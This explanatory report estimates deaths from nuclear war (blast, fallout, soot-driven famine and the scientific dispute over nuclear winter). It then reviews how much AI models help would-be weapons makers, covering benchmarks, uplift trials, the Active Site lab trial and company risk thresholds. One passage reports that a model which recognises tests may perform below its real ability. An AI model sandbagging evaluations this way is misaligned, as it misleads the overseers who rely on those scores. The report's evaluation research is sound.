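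The 2024 survey can be used to estimate roughly how the Iran war might change the risk of catastrophe. The median specialist then gave Iran a 25% chance of having a bomb by 2030, and thought a bomb would raise the risk from 5% to 7.5%. This implies a risk of about 4.2% without a bomb. If the attacks have doubled the chance of an Iranian bomb to 50%, the overall risk becomes about 5.8%, and if they have reduced it to 10%, about 4.5%. Either change is small compared with the disagreement among specialists. The war could matter more by affecting relations between the United States, Russia and China, because fighting between Russia and a NATO country would raise the same forecast to about 15%.

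## Estimating the deaths from nuclear war

The largest survey of nuclear risk asked about events that kill more than 10 million people, but published estimates of the deaths from a nuclear war range from tens of millions to more than five billion. Analysts assume how many warheads explode and where, estimate the deaths from blast, heat and radiation, then add deaths from fallout, hunger and the loss of power and trade. The evidence on deaths from the explosions comes mainly from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. The famine estimates depend on how much soot from burning cities would reach the upper atmosphere, which scientists have disputed since the 1980s.

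### Warheads and targets

The US National Academies' *Potential Environmental Effects of Nuclear War* (2025) proposes four scenarios for future modelling: a single detonation, an exchange of 150 warheads between regional powers, a moderate exchange of 400 between larger powers, and a large exchange of 2,000. It assumes that a country would fire about half its arsenal and keep the rest to deter other enemies. Many older studies assumed tens of thousands of warheads, more than exist today.

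The best-known recent estimates assume larger wars than the committee did. Lili Xia of Rutgers University and colleagues (2022) modelled five wars between India and Pakistan, with 100 to 500 weapons, and one between Russia and the United States and its allies, with 4,400. The largest war between India and Pakistan would take 140 more warheads than the roughly 360 they have, because the scenario used a projection of their 2025 arsenals that proved too high. The 4,400 weapons in the other war exceed the roughly 3,570 that Russia and the United States have deployed, though both countries have more in storage.

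Xia and colleagues counted only weapons that hit urban areas. In a real war, planners would aim many warheads at missile silos, submarine bases and command posts. Attacks on remote silos would burn far less material and kill fewer people by blast, but they would produce more fallout.

### Blast, heat and radiation

The Hiroshima bomb had a yield of about 15 kilotons, equal to the energy of 15,000 tons of TNT. The blast knocked down buildings, the flash of heat burned people and started fires far from the centre, and radiation killed others over the following weeks. Estimates of deaths by the end of 1945 range from about 70,000 to 140,000. The bomb also killed or injured about 90% of the city's doctors and nurses, so many people died of wounds that a working hospital could have treated.

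A single small weapon could kill a similar number of people today. In 2006 the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, estimated that a 10-kiloton bomb exploding in a shipping container at the port of Long Beach, California, would quickly kill about 60,000 people.

Analysts typically estimate the direct deaths from a nuclear war by taking the share of people who died at each distance from the centre of Hiroshima, increasing the distances for more powerful weapons, and applying the result to population maps of the target cities. Xia and colleagues used direct death tolls of this kind. The last column of the table gives the number of people who would have no food at the end of the second year after the war.

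| War | Weapons on cities | Yield of each (kilotons) | Direct deaths | Soot (million tonnes) | People without food |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| India and Pakistan | 100 | 15 | 27 million | 5 | 255 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 | 15 | 52 million | 16 | 926 million |
| India and Pakistan | 250 | 50 | 97 million | 27 | 1.43 billion |
| India and Pakistan | 250 | 100 | 127 million | 37 | 2.08 billion |
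| India and Pakistan | 500 | 100 | 164 million | 47 | 2.51 billion |
| United States, its allies and Russia | 4,400 | 100 | 360 million | 150 | 5.34 billion |

Direct deaths rise more slowly than explosive yield. The area that a blast destroys grows with the two-thirds power of the yield, so a 100-kiloton weapon destroys about 3.5 times as much area as a 15-kiloton weapon. In the table, the same increase in yield multiplies the deaths from 250 weapons by only 2.4, because fewer people live towards the edge of a city.

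Deaths rise more slowly than the number of weapons, because attackers run out of large, crowded cities. Each 100-kiloton weapon kills about 500,000 people on average in the war with 250 weapons, but about 82,000 in the war with 4,400.

The choice of targets can change the estimated death toll tenfold. In 2019 researchers at Princeton University simulated a war between Russia and NATO that began with battlefield weapons, moved to strikes on nuclear forces and ended with attacks on each side's 30 largest cities and economic centres. They estimated 34 million deaths in the first few hours, excluding deaths from fallout, compared with 360 million direct deaths in the table. Even the lower figure is more than three times the threshold in the survey.

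### Fallout, power and trade

A nuclear weapon that explodes near the ground produces much more local fallout than one that explodes high above a city, because it throws up radioactive dirt that falls back over the following hours and days. An attack on missile silos would need explosions close to the ground, so its death toll would depend heavily on the wind. Sébastien Philippe, a Princeton researcher, modelled such an attack on the American silos in 2023 and found that fallout could kill from a few hundred thousand to several million people.

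Radiation from fallout drops quickly. As a rule of thumb, it falls by a factor of ten for every sevenfold increase in the time since the explosion, so a level of 100 after one hour drops to about 10 after seven hours and about 1 after two days. People who stay inside a solid building for a few days could therefore avoid most of the dose, if someone tells them to and they have water.

Much less is known about deaths from the loss of electricity, medicine, fuel and trade. NTI's *Cascading Disasters, Systemic Risks, and Nuclear War* warns that even a limited exchange could raise food prices and disrupt water and power systems far from any explosion. There is no reliable way to estimate the resulting deaths, because they depend on how governments, markets and the public react. Most published totals leave these deaths out and are too low in that respect.

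### From city fires to lost harvests

A burning city produces black carbon, or soot, which absorbs sunlight. Rain washes soot out of the lower atmosphere within days or weeks, but the stratosphere, the layer above the weather, has almost no rain, so soot there can remain for years. Sunlight also heats the soot and the surrounding air, making the smoke rise further. Alan Robock, Owen Toon and their co-authors calculated in *Climatic consequences of regional nuclear conflicts* (2007) that the soot from 100 Hiroshima-size bombs on subtropical cities could cool the world and reduce rainfall for years.

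Smoke from large wildfires in Canada in 2017 and Australia in 2019 and 2020 rose into the stratosphere this way and stayed there for months, which is good evidence that sunlight can lift soot. But the smoke carried at most about 0.02 million tonnes of soot, less than a two-hundredth of the smallest amount in the table, so the fires are weak evidence about how much soot a nuclear war would produce.

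Xia and colleagues simulated the effects of soot in a climate model, then used the resulting temperature, sunlight and rainfall in models of crops and fisheries. With 5 million tonnes of soot, the average temperature over farmland fell by up to 1.5°C. With 150 million tonnes, it fell by up to 14.8°C, and some cooling lasted more than ten years. Coupe, Bardeen and colleagues (2019), in *Nuclear winter responses to nuclear war between the United States and Russia*, reported global average cooling of more than 8°C for the same 150 million tonnes in two climate models. For comparison, the world was about 5°C cooler than now in the last ice age.

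With 5 million tonnes of soot, the calories from the main crops fell by 7% over the first five years, a larger drop than any since global records began in 1961. They fell by up to half with 47 million tonnes and by about 90% with 150 million. Cold countries lost the most. In the India-Pakistan war with 27 million tonnes of soot, the food available fell by 81% in Russia and 60% in China. Excluding bomb damage, it rose slightly in India and by about a fifth in Pakistan. Most of the people who starved because of that war would live in countries that had not fought.

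### The assumptions about trade and diet

Xia and colleagues assumed that countries stop trading food and that people eat all stored food in the first year. In their model, each country then gives 1,911 kilocalories a day to as many people as possible and nothing to everyone else. They also assumed that people eat half the grain now fed to livestock and use the other half to keep some animals.

The assumption that international food trade stops accounts for much of the famine in the smaller wars. By the study's own calculation, ending trade in 2010 without any war would have left 5.2% of the world's people, or about 350 million, without enough food. That is more than the 255 million in the 5-million-tonne case, where people eat some of the grain that would have fed livestock. Total food available in that case is 13.5% higher than in 2010, so the shortage arises only because the study assumes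 that countries don't trade.

If countries shared food equally, everyone could eat normally in the 5-million-tonne case without giving up livestock. With 47 million tonnes, there would be enough food if people also ate all the feed grain and wasted nothing, so the same cooling could leave 2.5 billion people without food or, in principle, nobody. With 150 million tonnes, sharing would not be enough.

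Neither extreme is likely. Exporters would probably restrict sales, as several did in earlier food crises, but a complete and lasting end to trade is hard to imagine when some countries would have a surplus to sell. Xia and colleagues also did not account for farmers switching to hardier crops. *Nutrition in Abrupt Sunlight Reduction Scenarios* designs diets for the 150-million-tonne case from foods that could still be produced. The model also omits two things that would reduce harvests further: shortages of fuel and fertiliser, and crop damage from the extra ultraviolet light that would reach the ground as soot depleted the ozone layer.

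### The dispute over soot

Reisner and colleagues (2018) at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs nuclear weapons, challenged the smallest of these scenarios in *Climate impact of a regional nuclear weapons exchange*. They simulated the fires from one hundred 15-kiloton weapons in India and Pakistan, and then the effect on the climate. According to Mother Jones' *Even a Small Nuclear War Could Trigger a Global Apocalypse* (2019), about 4 million tons of carbon entered the air in the simulation, close to the 5 million that Robock's side expected. But most of it stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and only about 0.2 million tonnes reached the stratosphere. The simulated cooling was small and brief, with no nuclear winter.

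*The Impact of a Regional Nuclear Conflict between India and Pakistan* (Hess, 2020) traces the disagreement to the source of the soot and the kind of fire. Robock's group assumes that cities contain a lot of flammable material and that many fires merge into a firestorm, a single fire that draws in air from all sides and drives a column of smoke upwards. Hiroshima had a firestorm, but Nagasaki did not. A fire that the wind pushes along a front sends its smoke up less forcefully.

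Robock and his co-authors objected that the Los Alamos model used too little fuel, as if a suburb had burned, and wind too strong for a firestorm. They also objected that it simulated only 40 minutes of fire and left out the heat released when water vapour condenses into clouds, which would push the smoke higher.

In *Reply to Comment by Robock et al* (2019), the Los Alamos team ran the model with more fuel and argued that its wind speed, 2.4 metres a second, was low enough for a firestorm to form. They conceded that none had formed, but thought a firestorm unlikely in Indian and Pakistani cities because most buildings there are concrete. They defended the simulation's short length by arguing that most of the soot able to reach the upper atmosphere rises early, and agreed that the effect of clouds needs more research. They had assumed that all the burned fuel became soot, which overstates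 the amount of soot.

Concrete buildings burn less than Hiroshima's wooden houses did, but concrete cities also contain furniture, plastics, fuel and vehicles that burn, and nobody has good data on how much. Omitting cloud heating is a serious gap in a study of how high smoke rises. Robock has campaigned against nuclear weapons and his opponents work for a weapons laboratory, but neither fact shows whose physics is right.

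A third group, at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory, offers a way to reconcile them. *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* (Wagman and colleagues, 2020) modelled individual smoke plumes and fed the results into a climate model. According to ZME Science, simulated fires in dense cities cooled the world by 1 to 1.5°C, while those in suburbs had little or no effect. Much of the dispute may therefore be about how much fuel a typical target contains. The Los Alamos result is a useful correction to estimates for small weapons used on thinly built areas, but it gives little assurance about hundreds of larger weapons used on crowded city centres.

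How long soot would stay aloft is also uncertain. Wagman and colleagues found that it would affect the climate for about four years, compared with 8 to 15 years in earlier simulations. In a 2025 preprint, *Unexpected land-surface warming following a low-to-moderate forcing hypothetical nuclear war*, Cheung, Kushner and colleagues used a Canadian climate model to simulate 12 to 24 million tonnes of soot starting high in the atmosphere. More than two-thirds stayed below about 15 kilometres and disappeared within a year. The amount above that height fell by about 63% every three and a half years. How long the soot lasts has limited effect on the famine figures in the table, which count people at the end of the second year, but it would affect how soon farming recovered.

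Cheung and colleagues also found that doubling the soot from 12 to 24 million tonnes more than tripled the average cooling six to fifteen years after the war, from 0.17 to 0.62°C, because larger amounts of soot heat the air more and rise higher. In the 12-million-tonne case, the model produced slight warming in the first summer. Other models need to reproduce that result before anyone relies on it, especially since the Canadian model represents the stratosphere coarsely.

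### Changing one soot assumption

The India-Pakistan war with 250 weapons of 100 kilotons puts 37 million tonnes of soot in the upper atmosphere. Robock and Toon's group has generally assumed that rain removes about 20% of the soot on the way up, so the fires would have to produce about 46 million tonnes. Suppose that only the share of soot that reaches the upper atmosphere changes, and the 127 million direct deaths stay the same.

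| Share reaching the upper atmosphere | Soot there (million tonnes) | People without food | Total with direct deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 37 | 2.08 billion | 2.21 billion |
| 58% | 27 | 1.43 billion | 1.55 billion |
| 35% | 16 | 926 million | 1.05 billion |
| 11% | 5 | 255 million | 382 million |

The famine figures come from Xia and colleagues, for the same amounts of soot. The totals count a few people twice, because some of the people counted as starving would already have died in the explosions. Within this range, each extra million tonnes of soot leaves roughly 45 to 65 million more people without food. A modeller who expects 35% of the soot to rise high enough will therefore report less than half as many deaths as one who expects 80%, even if they agree about the bombs, the fires and the food system.

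In the Los Alamos simulation, about 6% of the soot reached the upper atmosphere. At that rate, less than 3 million tonnes would get there, and direct deaths could make up most of the total. The same 6% would cut the US-Russia war's figure from 150 million tonnes to about 11 million, and the number of people without food from 5.3 billion to roughly 600 million. This is a crude extrapolation, since Los Alamos modelled much smaller weapons and a much smaller war. But it suggests that even with the sceptics' figures, a US-Russia war could starve more people than it killed directly if trade stopped.

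The number and targets of the weapons have a similar effect. If each of the National Academies' 2,000 warheads produced as much soot as a warhead in the US-Russia war, together they would put about 68 million tonnes in the upper atmosphere. If only half hit cities and the rest added almost no soot, the total would be 34 million tonnes, and about 1.9 billion people would be without food.

### The National Academies and the UN panel

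Congress ordered the National Academies' study in its defence legislation for 2021. The committee reviewed existing research but did no modelling of its own. It did not estimate how much cooling or how many deaths any of its four scenarios would cause. Fallout was outside its remit.

The Academies concluded that scientists can simulate the climate fairly well but know much less about which weapons a country would use, how cities would burn, and how ecosystems and societies would respond. Each step depends on the one before it, so the uncertainty grows along the way. The committee recommended that several research groups run their models on the same scenarios and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming. It did not take a side in the dispute over soot, and *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross, 2025) describes scientists as still divided.

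According to UNODA's *Panel on the Effects of Nuclear War*, the UN General Assembly voted in December 2024 to create a 21-member scientific panel to study the physical and social effects of a nuclear war, including radiation, climate and agriculture, over days to decades. Human Rights Now's *Report on the Side Event at the 2026 NPT Review Conference II* (2026) describes the panel's consultation with governments and campaigners in New York on 30 April 2026. The panel also scheduled a session in Geneva for September. In November, *The Effects of a Nuclear War* (2026) by Pugwash, an international group of scientists concerned with disarmament, still described the UN assessment as under way. The panel must report in 2027 and has not yet published new casualty estimates.

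Existing research does not support the claim that nuclear war would kill everyone. Masao Tomonaga, a doctor who survived the Nagasaki bomb and is one of the panel's deputy chairs, told reporters at its first meeting that he hoped to show that nuclear war "would annihilate the human race" (The Japan Times).

### Whether nuclear war could end humanity

Fallout from the US-Russia war would be deadly for people near and downwind of the targets, but most of the Southern Hemisphere would receive comparatively little. The fallout is therefore unlikely to kill everyone, which people feared in the 1950s. The explosions would have a combined yield of 440 megatons, roughly the same as all atmospheric nuclear tests to date. Those tests took place over decades, mostly in remote places, and spread fallout worldwide. They probably caused many cancers, but the doses far from the test sites were far too low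 to kill people quickly.

Famine is the stronger argument for extinction. But Xia and colleagues estimated that even with 150 million tonnes of soot, no trade and little adaptation, about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in their calculation would have food at the end of the second year. Subtracting all 360 million direct deaths still leaves about a billion people. Australia and New Zealand fared better than most countries in their estimates, and none of the National Academies' scenarios included targets in the Southern Hemisphere. New Zealand researchers have calculated which frost-resistant crops could feed their country without imports (*Mathematical optimization of frost resistant crop production to ensure food supply*).

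An estimate of a billion survivors may be too high, because harvests would be at their lowest three to four years after the war, when fewer people would be left to farm, and fuel and spare parts might have run out. Survivors would also face disease, fighting over food and waves of refugees. But extinction would require these dangers together to kill everyone, including people on remote islands who fish and grow their own food. If 99.9% of today's population died, about 8 million people would remain, more than were alive for most of human history. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a review of possible causes, therefore concludes that nuclear war is unlikely to cause extinction directly.

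The remaining arguments that nuclear war could cause extinction are less direct. A war could destroy the institutions that protect people from other catastrophes, and the survivors might not recover before another one struck. Future arsenals could also be larger than today's. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 4% chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least a tenth of humanity by 2100 but only about a 0.07% chance that they would cause extinction. The specialists' medians were 8% and about 0.55%. Dividing the medians gives only a rough estimate, but it implies that superforecasters expected about one in fifty such catastrophes to end in extinction, and specialists about one in fifteen.

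## Measuring how much AI helps an attacker

Forecasters of nuclear war can assume the weapons exist, but an AI-enabled attack requires someone to make the weapon first, and AI matters only if it raises the chance of success. Researchers have tried to measure this increase, called uplift, by giving AI models written exams, by watching people plan or solve problems on a computer and, once on a large scale, by having beginners work in a laboratory. Models now outscore specialists on the exams, but the beginners in the laboratory gained little from using them. Much of the argument about AI-enabled weapons is over how to explain that difference.

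### Knowledge tests

Risk assessments most often cite the Virology Capabilities Test, which virologists wrote and reviewed. Its questions cover laboratory methods and troubleshooting experiments, and leave out explicitly hazardous material. In 2025, specialists answering questions from their own fields got about 22% right, while OpenAI's o3 got about 44%. According to METR (2026), a group that evaluates AI systems, o3 outscored 94% of the virologists.

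Participants in the survey that produced the 0.3% epidemic forecast also estimated when a model would beat the best of five teams of virologists on the test, and most chose a date after 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that o3 had matched such a team by April 2025, months after they answered.

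While models performed worse than specialists, a low score was good evidence of safety, because a model cannot provide information it lacks. A high score is much weaker evidence of danger, because the expert who wrote each question chose the relevant facts and used the right terms, whereas a beginner whose experiment has failed may not know which facts matter. Scores can also cover different parts of the test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses only the 107 of 279 questions that need no images, and warns that its results do not apply to the whole test. The omitted questions matter because a beginner would probably want to show the model a photograph of the failed experiment.

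Some newer tests come closer to practical work. *BenchBench-Protocol* (2026) collects 149 changes that scientists made to published procedures during real experiments, and checks whether a model can make the same change and adjust the later steps it affects. The best of nine models, Claude Opus 5, scored 59.2%, and the others scored between 34.1% and 47.1%. Scientists make such changes routinely, so a model that does very well on virology questions can still give unreliable help with ordinary lab work.

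Results are better when the work is done on a computer. *ABC-Bench* (2026) tests AI agents (models that can run software and carry out several steps on their own) on tasks that combine biology and programming. The leading models matched or exceeded human experts. In one demonstration, an OpenAI model wrote and ran instructions that made a laboratory robot assemble DNA. Robots could replace some of the manual skill that beginners lack, but someone still has to own the robot, supply it and notice when it fails. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Biological Risk of Agentic AI, Pt. 1* notes that there is no public evidence of an AI agent starting a weapons project or making a pathogen unsupervised.

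### Trials on a computer

In an uplift trial, researchers give some people an AI model and others only the internet, then compare their results. The first trials used weaker models and found little uplift. RAND reported in 2024 that teams with a language model wrote attack plans no more workable than those of teams without one. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 biology experts and 50 students and found small improvements that could have been due to chance.

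Later models did better. Anthropic gave participants up to two days to write a hypothetical plan for obtaining a biological weapon, using either the internet alone or Claude without its usual protections. Those who used Claude Opus 4 made fewer serious mistakes and scored about two and a half times as high as the internet group, according to Último Segundo's *Anthropic bloqueia tentativas de criar armas biológicas com IA* (2026), a Brazilian news report. A written plan is still much less than a working weapon, and graders have to guess whether the plan would work.

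*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest effect. Beginners worked on eight sets of biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% range 2.63 to 6.87). The models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so some beginners must have asked poor questions or overruled good answers. Practice with the models could therefore increase the effect.

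### The Active Site trial

None of these trials shows whether a beginner can do the work by hand. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an eight-week experiment that tested this. Active Site, a non-profit research group, ran the experiment in a laboratory in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025.

The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous biology. The other 76 had the internet with AI tools blocked. Each group worked for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Staff taught safety but no biology, and participants had to find their own methods and choose materials from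 a list that included irrelevant ones.

Together, the five tasks stood in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus of a kind used in gene therapy. The judges did not know which group had submitted each sample.

Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. If one more person with AI had succeeded and one fewer without it, the AI group would have done better. The result is therefore no evidence that AI made the beginners perform worse, and only weak evidence that it did not help them.

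Results on the individual tasks suggest a modest benefit. With AI, 68.8% of participants succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% without it, and they did so about six days sooner. On 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked, a larger share of the AI group succeeded. In an analysis they had not planned in advance, the researchers pooled the five tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely (95% range 0.74 to 2.62). That range includes no effect, and even some harm, but makes a threefold improvement unlikely for these models and these beginners.

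Hong and colleagues designed the trial expecting 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to finish. Because so few people did, the trial could easily have missed a real and worrying effect. It had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

Before the results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict how many participants would complete the core tasks (*How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*).

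| Median forecast | Internet only | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77 forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists, who know the work best, made the least accurate forecasts, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard it was to learn. Forecasters had underestimated how well the models would do on the written test, but they overestimated what beginners would manage with the models' help.

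### What the trial leaves open

Active Site's trial overstates what a beginner could do alone in two respects. Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, which an attacker would have to obtain without attracting attention. It also split the work into separate, simplified tasks, so finishing them does not show that someone could complete a whole project.

Other features could make the trial understate the danger. Participants had about 156 hours, roughly four weeks of full-time work, while a determined attacker could take a year. They could not study at home. They received four hours of training in using AI, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded a photograph. Luca Righetti, who helped to run the trial and built the bioterrorism estimates discussed earlier, writes for METR that nobody yet knows whether such trials overstate or understate the effect in real life.

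Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most useful resource, ahead of any single model. Over the weeks, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Watching someone handle cells may teach more than reading a description, which would limit how much text-based help can do for this kind of work.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) offers a different explanation: the models often gave bad advice. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation that helped to create the virology test, and RAND reviewed participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks from the DNA task, which begins with choosing materials, a step that can be done entirely on a computer. The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people with AI who requested materials as having chosen correctly.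 The notebooks showed that many had ordered several options and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had a combination and method that could have worked, and 12 of those (41%) succeeded.

If all 60 had received correct advice and succeeded at the same rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That assumption is generous, because the people who chose correctly were probably also more capable at the bench. Even so, the group lost about half its possible successes before manual skill mattered. Rodriguez and colleagues also found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes and handle badly worded questions better.

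That makes the trial a poor guide to current models, although better answers on a written test don't show that people would do better in practice. The newest models in the trial were GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, which participants received only in the last weeks, and nobody has published a repeat with the models of 2026. After learning the results, the forecasters expected a repeat in 2026 to find a 7% success rate with AI, and one in 2030 to find 11%. Those are small increases, and the same forecasters had earlier predicted much slower progress on the written test than AI went on to make.

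METR estimates that the trial cost $1.9 million, comparable to a leading biology exam for AI models. Righetti proposes repeating it every six months and thinks the shortage of people who can run such a trial is a bigger obstacle than money. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI companies, paid for part of the first trial and had a representative on its advisory board. Hong and colleagues registered their main measure in advance and did not tell the assessors who was in which group, which limits how far a funder could have influenced the result.

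### The companies' own thresholds

AI companies have to decide whether a model is dangerous before trials of this kind can finish. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help a person with basic training create a known threat. It first applied this rating in July 2025 as a precaution, saying it had no definitive evidence of such help. A model is rated "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the work without people. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on OpenAI's November 2026 safety report, quotes the company's finding that both models meet the High threshold.

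Anthropic took a similar step in May 2025, when it introduced stricter protections for Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people with a basic scientific background. Opus 4 was also among the models in the Active Site trial. The trial's weak result is consistent with Anthropic's decision, which required only that a danger could not be ruled out, because the result's upper limit was 2.6 times.

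In September 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.1 had reached its CB-1 level but not CB-2, "with some uncertainty". A CB-1 model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A CB-2 model could stand in for the rare experts whose shortage holds back the development of new weapons. In June, Anthropic had called the same decision about Mythos 5 "a much less clear judgment" than for earlier models, and said that without safeguards the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic expected the smaller Claude Sonnet 5 to give limited help to people who lack the ability to make such weapons.

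The evidence behind these decisions is weaker than the confident labels suggest. Mowshowitz's *Fable and Mythos 5.2* quotes Anthropic's account of an exercise in which expert teams spent up to 16 hours on research plans, using harmless substitutes for weapons work. Graders estimated that the teams would have needed 15 working days to reproduce their reports without Mythos 5.2. The equivalent estimate for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 8.4 days. Sixteen hours is two working days, so the newer estimate implies a speed-up of about seven times, but no team did the work without AI to test it. No report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model overestimated how new its ideas were.

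Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 falls short of CB-2 but objects that Anthropic has not said what score would have met the threshold. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists a revised version of that threshold, which covers new biological and chemical weapons, so judgements made at different dates may not be comparable. Companies have a commercial reason to avoid a finding that would delay a release, although a reputation for powerful models also helps sales.

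A model that can recognise a test may perform below its real ability. OpenAI reported that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than its predecessor. Possible underperformance casts far more doubt on low scores than on high ones, since a model cannot easily score well without the knowledge being tested.

### Outside checks and design tools

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models with the companies' cooperation. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 found that non-experts with AI were almost five times as likely as those with only the internet to write a workable procedure for recreating a virus. Zhang and colleagues found a similar gain, also in writing rather than laboratory work. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) also finds the evidence mixed, with larger gains on computer-based tasks than in the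 laboratory.

Outside checks on AI companies may soon become less independent. In November 2026 Britain announced an AI Biosecurity Lab with £100 million of public money and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *Silicon meets DNA* in the Hindustan Times. If the companies pay in full, they will provide two-thirds of the funding for a lab that is supposed to prevent their models from helping anyone build a weapon.

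Some developers of biological design tools withhold parts of them to prevent misuse. AISI's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes a test of whether a general-purpose model can reconstruct such a tool from published information. If it can, withholding parts of the original offers much less protection.

The clearest evidence of what design tools can do comes from Stanford University and the Arc Institute, a research centre in California. Researchers there used models trained on DNA to design complete genomes, and 16 of the roughly 300 designs they tried became working viruses that killed bacteria. The viruses cannot infect people, and the models' developers had kept viruses that infect humans, animals and plants out of the training data. Designing a virus that spreads well between people would be harder, because few measurements of such spread exist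 to train a model on and nobody could ethically run the test.

Drew Endy, a synthetic biologist at Stanford, considers the effect of today's chatbots on biological risk "relatively limited" and worries more about models built for biology, according to a Greek summary of *New York Times* reporting on enikos.gr. Such tools still take skill to use, and SecureBio's *2025 in Review* reports that AI agents can operate protein design tools but apply them inconsistently. For now, design tools mainly extend what a trained biologist with a laboratory could attempt, and no public trial has measured by how much.

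### Nuclear, radiological and chemical weapons

Advice is much less useful to someone who wants a nuclear weapon. Suppose a group has a chance m of obtaining enough highly enriched uranium or plutonium and a chance b of turning it into a working bomb, so its overall chance is m × b. Even perfect advice can only raise b to 100%, so the overall chance can never exceed m. With invented figures of one in 10,000 for m and 10% for b, the best possible AI would raise the overall chance from one in 100,000 to one in 10,000.

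Even before AI, lack of knowledge was a fairly weak barrier to building a nuclear weapon. In the 1960s, the Livermore weapons laboratory asked a few young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources. They produced a credible design in under three years, but they did not have to make the fissile material. An AI model might help someone look for stolen material, but it could not remove the guards, and would-be buyers in past smuggling cases were often dealing with undercover police.

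A state that can enrich uranium has a higher m and may gain more. AI could speed up its engineering, computer simulations or search for parts that other countries refuse to sell. But such a state already employs engineers, and the main restraint on Iran or South Korea is the fear of being attacked or losing an ally. Nobody has published a trial measuring how much AI helps a nuclear programme. On present evidence, AI should change the list of likely nuclear states very little.

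Radiological weapons need neither rare material nor much expertise, which leaves little for a model to add, and they would usually kill few people.

Chemical weapons lie between nuclear and biological ones. The knowledge is old and an individual can buy many ordinary chemicals, but governments restrict the main ingredients of nerve agents, and making these agents can kill the maker. Chemicals do not reproduce, so killing more people takes more of them. Aum Shinrikyo had trained chemists, ample money and a purpose-built plant, but its attack on the Tokyo subway killed 14 people. Help from AI could make attacks of that size more frequent without making them much larger.

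In 2022 a small American drug company reported that it had set its molecule-design software to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. In under six hours the software generated 40,000 candidate molecules, including known nerve agents. The company made none of them, and predicting that a molecule is toxic does not mean that anyone can manufacture it. Existing nerve agents are lethal enough for a terrorist, so new designs would not remove the main difficulties. OpenAI and Anthropic put chemical and biological weapons under the same thresholds, but nearly all the published trials concern biology, so the companies' conclusions about chemical weapons rest on much less evidence.

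### Hands-on skill and organisation

Sceptics of AI-enabled bioterrorism often cite Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's book *Barriers to Bioweapons* (2014), which draws on interviews with former Soviet and American weapons scientists. She argues that written instructions are only a small part of what a weapons programme needs. It also needs tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing the work and pass on in person, and managers who let specialists share what they know.

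The Soviet Union employed tens of thousands of people in its biological programme and could order any of them to cooperate. It still took years to move anthrax production to a new plant in Kazakhstan, even though the plant had detailed instructions and experienced staff. Secrecy kept scientists in one institute from learning what those in another had solved. Aum Shinrikyo's attempts at biological weapons failed partly because it released a harmless strain of anthrax. Its leader also set impossible deadlines and promoted people for loyalty. Ouagrham-Gormley's argument implies that if well-funded organisations struggled this much, a chatbot will not make a lone beginner succeed.

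Good advice might have prevented some of these failures, but not others. Aum's members might have learned from a model that their strain was harmless, but a model could not have given them a better leader. The Soviet programme is also an imperfect guide to a lone attacker, because it aimed to produce tonnes of stable material for missiles, and someone trying to start an epidemic with a contagious disease would not need such quantities. A lone attacker has no colleagues to hide secrets from, but also nobody to supply a missing skill.

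Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) reply in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that critics lump together skills that differ greatly in difficulty. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it, and can learn to follow a whole procedure and recognise common faults in weeks to months. They put learning to adapt a procedure at months to years, and learning to diagnose a failure that no manual describes at years. They argue that the simplest route to misuse needs only the basic skills, and note that American students earned about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022.

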